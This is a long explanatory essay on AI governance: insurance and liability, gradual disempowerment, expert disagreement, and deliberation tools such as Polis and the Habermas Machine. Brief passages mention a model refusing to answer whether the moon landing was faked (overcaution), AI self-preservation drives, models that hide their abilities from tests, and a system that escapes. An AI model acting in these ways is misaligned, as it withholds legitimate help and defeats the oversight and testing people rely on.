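| Avoidance | Make the dangerous use harder or riskier | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | Help police in different countries to catch and prosecute fraudsters |
| Defence | Make the attempt less likely to succeed | Train staff, flag suspicious emails and restrict access to sensitive files | Call back on a known number and require a second person to approve large payments |
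| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Keep misleading documents among the real ones | Freeze and trace the money, and warn other companies |

The effects of avoidance, defence and remedy multiply. In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000, for a total of $500,000. If avoidance cuts the attempts to 600, defence cuts the success rate to 2% and remedy recovers 40% of each loss, the total falls to $72,000. But if AI then lets criminals make ten times as many attempts, the total rises to $720,000, more than it was before anyone adapted.

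Society therefore has to keep adapting. Bernardi and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which people assess the risks, look for possible responses, carry out the best ones, measure whether they worked, and start again. They call a society's capacity to do this "resilience". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the word more broadly, to include both measures that keep essential services running during a shock and measures that make society less vulnerable to the next one. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) notes a tension between preserving a system and transforming it. For example, a bank that refunds its customers after a wave of voice fraud but still accepts a voice as proof of identity has preserved its system but left it just as vulnerable.

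The cycle can be slow. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues therefore recommend that AI companies release their strongest models in stages and that safety institutes in different countries coordinate their testing, to give everyone else time to prepare. They present adaptation as a complement to limits on AI. A country that adapts without cooperation from developers or other governments gets less warning.

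### Who pays for the harm

A company has little reason to pay for precautions if other people bear the losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, so both now save money when they stop a suspicious payment.

A regulator made that rule under powers from Parliament, but courts can create similar pressure without a new law. Mills (2026), in *Morningstar DBRS Links AI Failures to Credit Ratings*, notes that American tort law, which lets people sue those who harm them, already applies to AI. So do laws on consumer protection and discrimination.

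Liability has limits because it gives a company reason to prevent only the harm it expects to pay for. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $200 million accident by one percentage point. It prevents $2 million of harm on average, so it is worth taking. But if the company expects to pay for less than half of that harm, liability alone doesn't give it enough reason to take the precaution.

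| The company's situation | Average saving from the precaution | Does it pay for the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| It would have to pay for all the harm | $2 million | Yes |
| It has only $50 million to pay with | $0.5 million | No |
| It could pay, but victims could prove the cause only 30% of the time | $0.6 million | No |

Both failures are likely with advanced AI. Even the largest developer could not compensate the world for a pandemic. Victims may also be unable to trace a harm to one company if an anonymous user modified its model or if several AI systems contributed. Liability is also harder to enforce across borders. An American court can order a Chinese developer to pay damages but may be unable to enforce the order if the company has no assets in the United States.

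Gabriel Weil, an American legal scholar, has proposed a partial answer to the problem of very large harms. Courts would award extra damages after a small accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, so that the developer pays in advance for a harm it could not afford to compensate afterwards. Judges would have to estimate the size and likelihood of a disaster that did not happen, and their estimates would be difficult to make and easy to dispute.

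### Insurance as a source of rules

An insurer can turn the distant risk of a lawsuit into a yearly premium. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured when explosions were common. AI insurers could likewise offer better terms to careful clients. Mills reports that underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, now routinely ask which AI systems a company uses and how it tests and oversees them. If premiums did not depend on the answers, insurance could make companies more careless, because they would no longer fear the loss.

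Insurers can also refuse to cover AI. In January 2026 an American organisation that writes standard policy wording introduced general liability clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. By July about 2,370 filings for such exclusions were in force across 49 states, according to Mills. A business without cover may become more careful, but if it cannot afford to pay, its victims get nothing. Some London market insurers do sell explicit AI cover, typically with special limits and conditions.

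One reason for their caution is that insurance works best when clients' losses are independent. If 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, the insurer expects to pay about $10 million and will almost always pay less than $20 million. If all of them rely on one AI model that fails everywhere at once, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion. Using different providers may not solve this. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning from the insurer Zurich and the University of St. Gallen that losses can spread even when providers differ.

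The American nuclear industry had a similar problem because private insurers would cover only part of its risk of very large losses. In 1957 Congress capped the industry's liability for an accident and promised public money above what insurers would provide. Insuring the largest risks may therefore require legislation, even though insurance is supposed to replace it.

### What the credit-rating reports amount to

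Insurers also have to satisfy the agencies that rate their ability to pay, because a lower rating can make borrowing more expensive and drive away clients. In December 2026, *AI laggards face higher costs, slower claims* (Bolivar, 2026) reported that the rating agency Morningstar DBRS now treats AI governance as the central credit issue for insurers. Mills also reports that the agency linked weak oversight of AI to higher costs, slower claims and weaker ratings, but gives no figure for how much a rating would change.

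The agency's earlier commentary suggests this is a change of emphasis, not a new test. In July 2025, its analysts Dreff, Sethi and Alvarez (2025) already described the risks of adopting AI as "an important part of our credit risk analysis" in *Insurance Companies Increasingly Look to AI for Growth and Profitability*. They worried about mispriced policies, lawsuits over rejected claims and small insurers with weak controls. Recamara (2026) attributes a similar view to S&P Global Ratings in *AI governance will separate winning insurers from laggards*.

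These ratings assess insurers' own use of AI, so they put no direct pressure on frontier developers. They would affect a developer only if insurers refused to buy its models without better evidence of safety. Such refusals could improve claims software, but they are unlikely to affect how a developer trains its most capable system.

### How reasonable adaptations could remove human influence

A bank might use AI to catch AI-assisted fraud because its staff are too slow. Its regulator then needs AI to audit the bank, and customers need AI to challenge its decisions. Each step is sensible, but eventually nobody may understand why the bank refused a payment.

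In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that people across whole societies could lose influence over their economies, governments and cultures, even if no AI system plots against them. These institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. Wages make up about 60% of the American economy, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does the work better, institutions will no longer need people, who will also lose the income and influence that made their choices matter.

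States funded by oil revenue are the paper's closest existing example. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes can ignore more of their demands. AI could reduce citizens' influence further. Even an oil-rich dictator needs human police, who can refuse orders, but AI could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues think people could stay rich for a while as they lost influence, which would make the loss hard to notice. In the worst case, people might eventually be unable to afford land, energy or food.

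Attempts to solve one part of the problem can make another part worse. If AI takes most jobs, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but citizens would rely on the government for food when it no longer needed their taxes. If the government also controlled AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they believed.

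This is a serious objection to adapting without coordination. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing revenue from AI and restricting what AI systems can own. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because each one gives up something valuable. Companies would have reason to evade them, and a country that adopted them alone could fall behind. The most powerful economies might then be those whose people had the least power. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process, though they think intervention is still possible.

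### Replies to the disempowerment argument

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in charge, with supervising AI becoming a larger part of many jobs. They also doubt that poorly controlled AI gives companies a lasting advantage. The history of the robotaxi company Cruise supports this. After one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended its permits, and its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the service the following year. Everyone could see that failure, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about systems that do what their owners ask while society as a whole drifts away from what people want.

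*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind such scenarios for their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. That assumption may be wrong, since mass unemployment could cause unrest or reduce the demand that pays for new data centres. Such an interruption would be painful, but it could give people a chance to change course.

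The comparison with oil states also gives some reason for hope. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, probably because it had strong institutions before it found oil. This suggests that countries should strengthen courts, elections and tax systems before AI takes over much of the work. However, Norway still needs its people's labour, so its example shows only that institutions can survive while the state still partly depends on its people.

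Another reply accepts the danger and concludes that societies need more adaptation. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues that society would have to manage much of a gradual loss of control downstream, through how it integrates AI and meets people's needs. Bernardi and colleagues apply their own method to the same danger and suggest measures such as limits on automating high-stakes decisions, human approval for some of these decisions, and agencies with the power to remove a harmful AI system from an important role. Governments could start on all of these at home, but competition between countries would still make them hard to maintain.

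Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to track AI's share of the economy, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make, and whether legislation is becoming too complex for people to follow. A government could use these measures to spot a decline in human influence and act before its citizens lose the power to demand action.

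## How deep the disagreements go, and whether deliberation narrows them

Plans for countries to sign a treaty, deter one another or adapt alone all depend on assumptions about why the countries have not already agreed. Better evidence can narrow a dispute about facts, but conflicting interests call for a bargain, and differing values call for rules that accommodate them. Researchers have tried to measure all three kinds of disagreement, and some have built tools to narrow them.

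### Moral instincts about machines

*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is probably the largest study of what people want machines to do. It began as an online game in which visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose who should die. In one case, the car could hit three elderly people who were crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including how many people were at risk, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

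Respondents most strongly preferred to save people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones, choosing the young about three times in four. Respondents' own age, sex, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to their answers.

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers. This produced a Western cluster, an Eastern one that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one made up largely of Latin America. The clusters differed mostly in the strength of their preferences. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for saving people over pets was weaker in the Southern one. A follow-up study, *Universals and variations in moral decisions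 made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020), used 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. It similarly found the same pattern of preferences in every country, but large national differences in how strongly people held them.

The Moral Machine's visitors volunteered, so they do not represent their countries. They also had to choose which group would die. When the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people a car that treats everyone equally, most chose it. Public agreement also does not settle policy, as German guidelines from 2017 forbid self-driving cars to discriminate by age despite the strong public preference for saving children.

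The clusters don't match today's AI blocs either, so people's moral instincts about car crashes evidently have little to do with which bloc their government joins. Japan, a founding member of Pax Silica, is in the same cluster as Pakistan, which signed the Shanghai agreement.

### Shared words in ethics guidelines

Organisations that write AI principles also seem to agree, at least in their wording. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) compared 84 sets of ethics guidelines from companies, governments and other bodies.

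| Principle | Guidelines that include it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Avoiding harm | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appeared in all 84 guidelines, and the same word often meant different things. Some organisations used "transparency" to mean publishing source code, while others meant explaining how they used people's data or admitting what a system could not do. Data protection offices and non-profits mainly proposed audits, while companies tended to prefer technical solutions. An audit gives an outsider some power over the company, so this apparent disagreement about a word's meaning may be a conflict of interests.

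The United States and Britain produced 34 of the documents. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, although some took part through international bodies. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists several later, broader reviews, including one from 2023 that found 17 common principles in 200 guidelines. The paper also cites a 2022 comparison of 70 guidelines, whose author complained that the guidelines largely ignored how to put the principles into practice.

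### Why AI experts disagree about catastrophe

Experts who read the same research disagree widely about how dangerous advanced AI will be, even though this is a question of fact. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics.

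| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

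At least a fifth of the experts thought both that researchers should be concerned and that people exaggerate the risks, since the first and third shares add up to 120%. Field found that the experts tended to fall into two loose camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that expects it to become an agent people may not be able to control.

People in the "tool" camp knew less about safety research. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that surviving and gaining resources would be useful to systems with very different goals. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such ideas. But the correlation between knowing this term and disagreeing that risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to study safety,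 which would produce the same correlation.

Field directly tested whether reading changes opinions by randomly assigning each person one of four short texts. Three warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. Opinions barely changed, and the warnings had no clearly greater effect than the article. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so the test could have missed a small effect. The answers also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, which may have changed people's opinions more than any essay would.

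Longer discussion has not narrowed disagreements much more. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for about eight weeks of reading and argument. At the end, the typical worried participant put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20%, and the typical sceptic at about 0.12%. Neither side had changed its view much. The organisers attributed part of the gap to differences in general outlook, such as how far to trust theoretical arguments about events that have never happened. A dispute about facts can therefore be as hard to resolve as one about values when the evidence that would settle it does not yet exist.

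### Wanting rules but not the same rule-maker

In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, about 70% said that AI needs regulation. The survey, by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, is cited in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026).

People disagree more about who should regulate AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. The two countries that build most of the leading models were the least trusted of the three. Neither survey measured what people would give up for regulation, such as cheaper services or a national lead in AI.

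Governments, unlike survey respondents, have to live with the agreements they make. In the UN consultations, they favored capacity-building while most other groups put safety first, but this difference may be smaller than it looks. The form that the Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) filled in listed seven themes and let each respondent pick up to four. If, for example, 80% of governments picked capacity-building and 75% picked safety, capacity-building would rank first even though most governments picked both.

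The word "safety" also covered different worries. The coalition, a civil-society group, asked the UN to move beyond a narrow focus on "AI safety" and address harms that people already suffer, especially in poorer countries. Still, respondents asked for the process to continue after July in more than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, IT-Online reported.

Speeches at the UN in September 2026 show the interests involved more clearly. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) report in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* that Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". India defended each nation's right to develop its own models. Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa linked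 AI to their minerals, which give them something to bargain with.

A government that fears exclusion might accept safety tests in return for computing power or guaranteed access to models. Such a deal would not satisfy Argentina's president, Javier Milei, whose objection is at least partly about values. He objected to giving officials the power to limit what other people create.

Governments and experts seem to be moving closer together on the facts. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a private Brookings discussion in July saw growing agreement about risks to jobs, biological security and personal autonomy, partly because of recent scientific reports. According to the UN Innovation Network, the Geneva co-chairs' list of converging views also included human rights, particularly the protection of children, and the need for cooperation because no government can govern AI alone.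 Agreeing that cooperation is necessary does not settle who would have to give something up.

### How Polis rewards agreement across groups

Polis, an open-source tool that grew out of the Occupy protests in Seattle, is designed to discourage people from provoking their opponents, which most online discussions reward. Participants read each other's short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add their own statements but cannot reply to anyone else's.

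The software then looks for groups of people who vote alike, so nobody has to declare a party or religion. It starts with a table that has a row for each person and a column for each statement. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the directions in which people's votes differ most and uses two of them to place everyone on a map. A clustering method then groups people who are close together on the map.

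For each statement, Polis estimates what share of each group agrees and multiplies the shares together. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, call the result "group-aware consensus". An invented example with 700 people in group A and 300 in group B shows how it differs from a majority vote:

| | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
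| Statement 1 | 90% | 20% | 69% | 0.18 |
| Statement 2 | 70% | 66% | 69% | 0.46 |

Ordinary voting would rank the statements about equally, but Polis ranks the second far higher. The share of each group that agrees counts equally, regardless of the group's size, so the smaller group can give a statement a low score even when the larger group strongly supports it. A minority scattered across both groups doesn't have this protection. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 80% of every group agrees, the score is 0.64 with two groups but only 0.33 with five.

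Polis had its best-known test in Taiwan, where officials used it in 2015 to find out what people wanted done about Uber. Audrey Tang, a former digital minister and an advocate of the tool, describes the results in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at Google DeepMind. Tang says that participants took three weeks to produce ideas that left "everybody slightly happier and nobody very unhappy", and that the agreed principles became law.

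The participants had agreed on principles, but Uber accepted a solution only after Taiwan made refusal expensive by raising its fines. Uber then suspended its service in February 2017, and came back two months later in partnership with licensed car-rental companies. Tang's claim that the deliberation "seamlessly resolved the conflict" is therefore too generous.

Taiwan later combined Polis with face-to-face discussion by video to address investment scams that used deepfakes of famous people in online advertisements. Many citizens wanted action without censorship. The government sent 200,000 text messages inviting people to take part, then chose 447 who reflected the population to meet at 44 virtual tables. Their proposals included making platforms pay for victims' full losses. Tang reports that more than 85% supported the final package and that the legislature passed amendments within months.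 The topic was favourable because few voters oppose action against scams, but participants also had to agree on a remedy, which is harder than agreeing that a problem exists.

### Training a model on the public's principles

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to let the public write rules for a chatbot. They built on constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to give answers that fit a written list of principles. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI.

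The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and instructions this kind of training could not carry out, which left 275 statements. Polis found two groups of voters. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and rewrote them as instructions for training.

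People agreed more than one might expect. On the median statement, the split was equivalent to a vote of about 88% to 12%. But many statements were general, and almost everyone can support a respectful AI.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same. The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and tended to describe what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

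The models scored about the same in mathematics and language. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories of a standard test of stereotypes, including those about disability, age and race. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists know it was real, while the other model refused to answer. But it declined questions about political opinions more often, and its answers were slightly less similar to those of every American political group than the other model's were.

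*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection. The lowest-scoring statement included scored about 0.72, so with two groups, at least 72% of each had to agree, or about 85% of each if both groups agreed at the same rate. That is far more than a bare majority, although a quarter of one group could still be overruled.

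Conflicts between principles are a harder problem, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve them. They had no direct measure of whether it followed its constitution, a gap that *C3AI* (2025) also pointed out. They defend the experiment as a first step and suggest repeating it with communities in other countries. People in different countries might well choose different principles, and the method does not determine which should govern a model they all use.

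### An AI mediator

Polis picks out statements that people already agree on, while the "Habermas Machine", named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, writes new statements. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reported experiments with it in the journal *Science* in October 2024. More than 5,700 people in Britain took part.

Small groups considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote an opinion, and a language model drafted several statements meant to express the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the best combined ranking. The members then criticised that statement, the system revised it, and they voted.

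To compare the machine with people, the researchers also had one participant in each group write a statement, with a bonus for a good one. The others preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest advantage over amateurs. A trained mediator might have done better, and would also have corrected false claims and kept the discussion on topic, which the machine's designers acknowledge it does not do.

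After the process, the researchers' measure of agreement within groups was about eight percentage points higher, roughly the change if four people in every hundred switched sides on an evenly split question. The machine's revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms rather than simply repeating the majority's view. A virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the British population, produced similar results.

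The participants were strangers discussing public policy with little at stake. A mediator can help people who misunderstand each other, but two governments may understand each other well and still compete for the same supply of chips.

### How expert reports handle dissent

Two prominent expert statements of agreement on AI risk deal with dissent in opposite ways. The International AI Safety Report describes it openly. Its first full edition, in January 2025, had 96 contributors, including an advisory panel with nominees from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The nominees could comment, but the independent experts had full discretion over the text.

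The report stated that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and others see a modest risk that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. An interim version in 2024 included an Irish panel member's complaint that its language might make the outlook seem bleak whatever people did. Readers can therefore see where experts disagree, but they get less guidance on what to do.

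The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities avoids much of the disagreement by leaving out policy and covering only research, which is easier to agree on. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries, including people from American and Chinese institutions, met in Singapore in April 2025. They listed research that would be useful to everyone, under three headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. They argued that rivals can gain from sharing some safety knowledge, as competing aircraft makers do.

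A researcher who expects catastrophe and one who doubts it can both want better tests, so the Singapore document is close to the incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas recommend. The document does not commit anyone to stopping if a test goes badly.

Expert agreement has not guaranteed political support. The United States backed the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report but declined to back the next one, in February 2026, although scientists still had common ground.

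### Rough consensus in internet standards

Groups that have to make a decision cannot always wait until everyone agrees. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards, has worked by "rough consensus" for decades. In 1992 David Clark, one of the internet's early architects, summed up its approach: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code."

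Under rough consensus, the group must address every serious objection but need not satisfy every objector. Suppose 100 engineers support a design and five say it will fail on slow connections. If nobody can answer that objection, the group does not have rough consensus. If tests show that the design works on slow connections, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the five still object. Members sometimes hum to show their preference, which helps the chair find out what needs discussion but does not count as a vote. Anyone who thinks the chair has ignored an argument can appeal.

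Rough consensus is stricter than a majority vote, which can override objectors without answering them, but looser than the UN's consensus procedure, which a single objection can defeat. It works best when tests can settle the argument, which is why Clark mentioned running code. It can stall when interests are at stake. In 2013 an IETF group could not decide which of two video formats web browsers should support, because companies disagreed about patents and licence fees as well as quality. A year later the group resolved this by requiring browsers to support both.

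Experts writing safety tests for AI could use the same rule. An engineer could object that a test would miss a model that hides its abilities, because others can check that claim. But an engineer whose objection is that the test would help competitors, which isn't something others can check, has a reason to present it as a technical objection. The IETF also relies on members to accept a chair's judgement and on companies to adopt the standards voluntarily. Dissatisfied participants can go elsewhere. In 2019 the Chinese company Huawei and its partners took a proposal for a redesigned internet protocol to the UN's telecommunications agency, where governments have more influence.

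### From citizens and engineers to rival states

The experiments with Polis and the Habermas Machine measured opinions during or soon after the discussion, so they do not show lasting changes in people's views. Tang replies that discussion in small groups can have effects that last for years. A study in another field by James Fishkin and colleagues gives this some support. In 2019 more than 500 American voters spent a weekend discussing national issues, and a year later their voting intentions still differed from those of a control group. The researchers attributed this mainly to greater political engagement, which is different from lasting agreement.

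None of these methods bound the people in power, either. Taiwan's legislature chose to act on the citizens' proposals. Anthropic later took a principle on disability rights from the public's constitution and added it to the one it used for its Claude models, but it decided for itself how much to adopt. Tang proposes that developers commit beforehand to a code written by the public, provided the process meets agreed standards of fairness. A company could still break that commitment unless a law or contract enforced it.

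No published experiment has used these tools to produce an agreement between rival states. Unlike citizens, diplomats who hear a good argument can't simply change sides, because they have instructions and have to persuade a government at home. Tang argues that many conflicts persist because the two sides are arguing about different things. During Taiwan's debate on same-sex marriage, one side was defending individual rights and the other was worried about ties between families. Once both understood this, the government could let couples marry without creating kinship between their relatives.

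Some of the conflict over AI may have a similar solution. Governments that ask for access and governments that ask for safety could each get much of what they want from an agreement that provides both. The competition between Washington and Beijing for a military lead is harder to resolve this way, because each side's gain is largely the other's loss, and explaining this more clearly would not end the competition.

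## Whether competitors restrain themselves without an enforcer

Competitors with conflicting interests sometimes hold back even though nobody can make them. Researchers study when this happens by paying volunteers to play games in which each player can profit at the group's expense. AI developers also have a track record, which includes promises to governments, pauses in training and, in 2026, several proposals to slow down together.

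### What talk and penalties add

Elinor Ostrom's field studies found communities that managed a shared resource by themselves, but communities differ in so many ways that it was hard to tell why some succeeded. In 1992 Ostrom, Walker and Gardner tested two possible reasons in a laboratory, in *Covenants with and without a Sword*. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes's 1651 claim that "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

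In each round, eight students each divided 25 tokens between a safe investment and a shared pool. The pool paid well when it held few tokens, but every extra token lowered the return on all the others. If the group put in X tokens, it earned 18X − X²/4 more than it would have from the safe investment. This gain peaks at 324, when X is 36. But players who think only of their own profit put in 8 tokens each, for a total of 64, and the group's gain is then 128, about 40% of the maximum.

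| What players could do | Share of the maximum profit | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Pay a fee to fine another player, without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once and choose to have fines | 93% | 90% |

Groups that could neither talk nor fine each other did even worse than predicted for purely selfish players. Groups that could only talk earned more than twice as much, although nobody could enforce what they agreed. Groups that could only fine each other were more careful with the pool, but punishing each other, sometimes in revenge, cost them more than they gained, so they ended up with less than groups that could do neither. Groups that discussed the problem and then adopted their own system of fines did best, but only a handful did so, and they may have been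 more cooperative to begin with.

A later experiment, *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also found that talk helped a great deal. But fines between players did not increase cooperation, even when the players could also talk. In the earlier study, such penalties did add to the benefit of talk.

### Disasters at known and unknown thresholds

The losses from overusing a pool grow gradually with each token, but some dangers arrive suddenly, once a group passes a threshold. In 2008 the German biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues modeled this kind of danger in a game. Six students had €40 each and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, an average of €20 from each player, everyone kept their remaining money. If it fell short, each player risked losing all the money they had left.

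| Chance of losing everything if the group fell short | Average amount kept by someone who paid nothing in a group that fell short | Amount kept by someone who paid €20 in a group that succeeded | Groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | None of 10 |

Half the groups failed, most of them narrowly, even when success would have left everyone far better off. The players chose anonymously and could not talk. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew about the danger.

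In one experiment, 400 students at the University of Magdeburg played in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group contributed too few, each member lost about €15. Before contributing, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

| Result | Players knew the group needed 150 chips | Players knew only that it needed between 100 and 200 |
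|---|---|---|
| Average target proposed | 152 | 166 |
| Average total pledged | 147 | 158 |
| Average total contributed | 151 | 77 |
| Players who gave less than they pledged | 2% | 82% |
| Groups that avoided the disaster | 8 of 10 | None of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold promised more than those who did, but gave about half as much. Self-interest explains why they gave less. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and the other nine players give 15 each, the tenth can prevent a €15 loss by paying €6 for the last 15 chips. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth 15 cents to each player, and each also receives the usual 5 cents per chip. An expensive chip is therefore worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the player who pays €1 for it.

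The game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when players don't know the threshold. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be had no such effect. All ten groups avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, even though the loss could be anything from €10 to €20.

A newer experiment suggests how precise a warning would have to be to increase cooperation. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, started from a similar game. According to Lancaster University's *Uncertainty and cooperation in the fight against climate change*, the researchers told some groups partway through that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, which cut the uncertainty by 70%. They told other groups that it lay between $108 and $132, a cut of 90%, and only these groups cooperated significantly more than groups that got no warning.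 The researchers estimate that people need to know a threshold to within about 10%.

No AI researcher can locate danger that precisely. Experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely, let alone at what level of capability it would begin. The experiments imply that showing governments where the danger starts may do more for cooperation than convincing them that a catastrophe would be terrible. AI is also harder than these games because a careful developer cannot make up for a reckless one whose system escapes, whereas a generous player's contributions can make up for a stingy player's. Even in the known-threshold games, each of the two failures came from a single player who broke a pledge.

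### How far students can stand in for companies

The students had equal resources and a few euros at stake, and they left after about an hour. Developers have unequal resources and billions of dollars at stake, and they deal with each other for years. A chief executive or a minister also acts on behalf of shareholders or voters, who may replace them for giving up more than rivals do. Some of these differences make cooperation harder, but repeated dealings should make it easier.

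There is some evidence that behaviour in games carries over to real life. The economists Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt had fishers in north-eastern Brazil play a cooperation game and then examined their equipment. Those who had cooperated more used shrimp traps with larger holes, which let young shrimp escape. But these fishers decided for themselves, unlike a company with a board and investors. The experiments are most useful for showing which conditions help people cooperate, such as talking to each other and knowing the threshold, and are poor evidence of how often companies would cooperate.

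Another dangerous industry has tried self-regulation. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, which had no penalties at first. In 2000 the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members' factories were reducing their pollution more slowly than those of other chemical companies. Some companies may have joined to improve their image without changing much else.

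American nuclear operators had more success after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when they set up an institute whose inspectors visit every plant and compare its performance with the others'. The operators knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them, and a government regulator could shut a plant whose managers ignored the inspectors. AI developers also risk a shared public backlash, but they mostly lack a regulator with that power.

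### Audits of companies' promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, and 16 companies had signed by the following summer. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) breaks each commitment into specific criteria and checks the companies' public disclosures against them.

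OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The weakest area was protecting model weights, where the 16 companies averaged 17% and 11 scored zero. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, took the top six places, each with at least 60%. Membership may have helped, but these companies also have more safety staff and face more public attention than most of the others.

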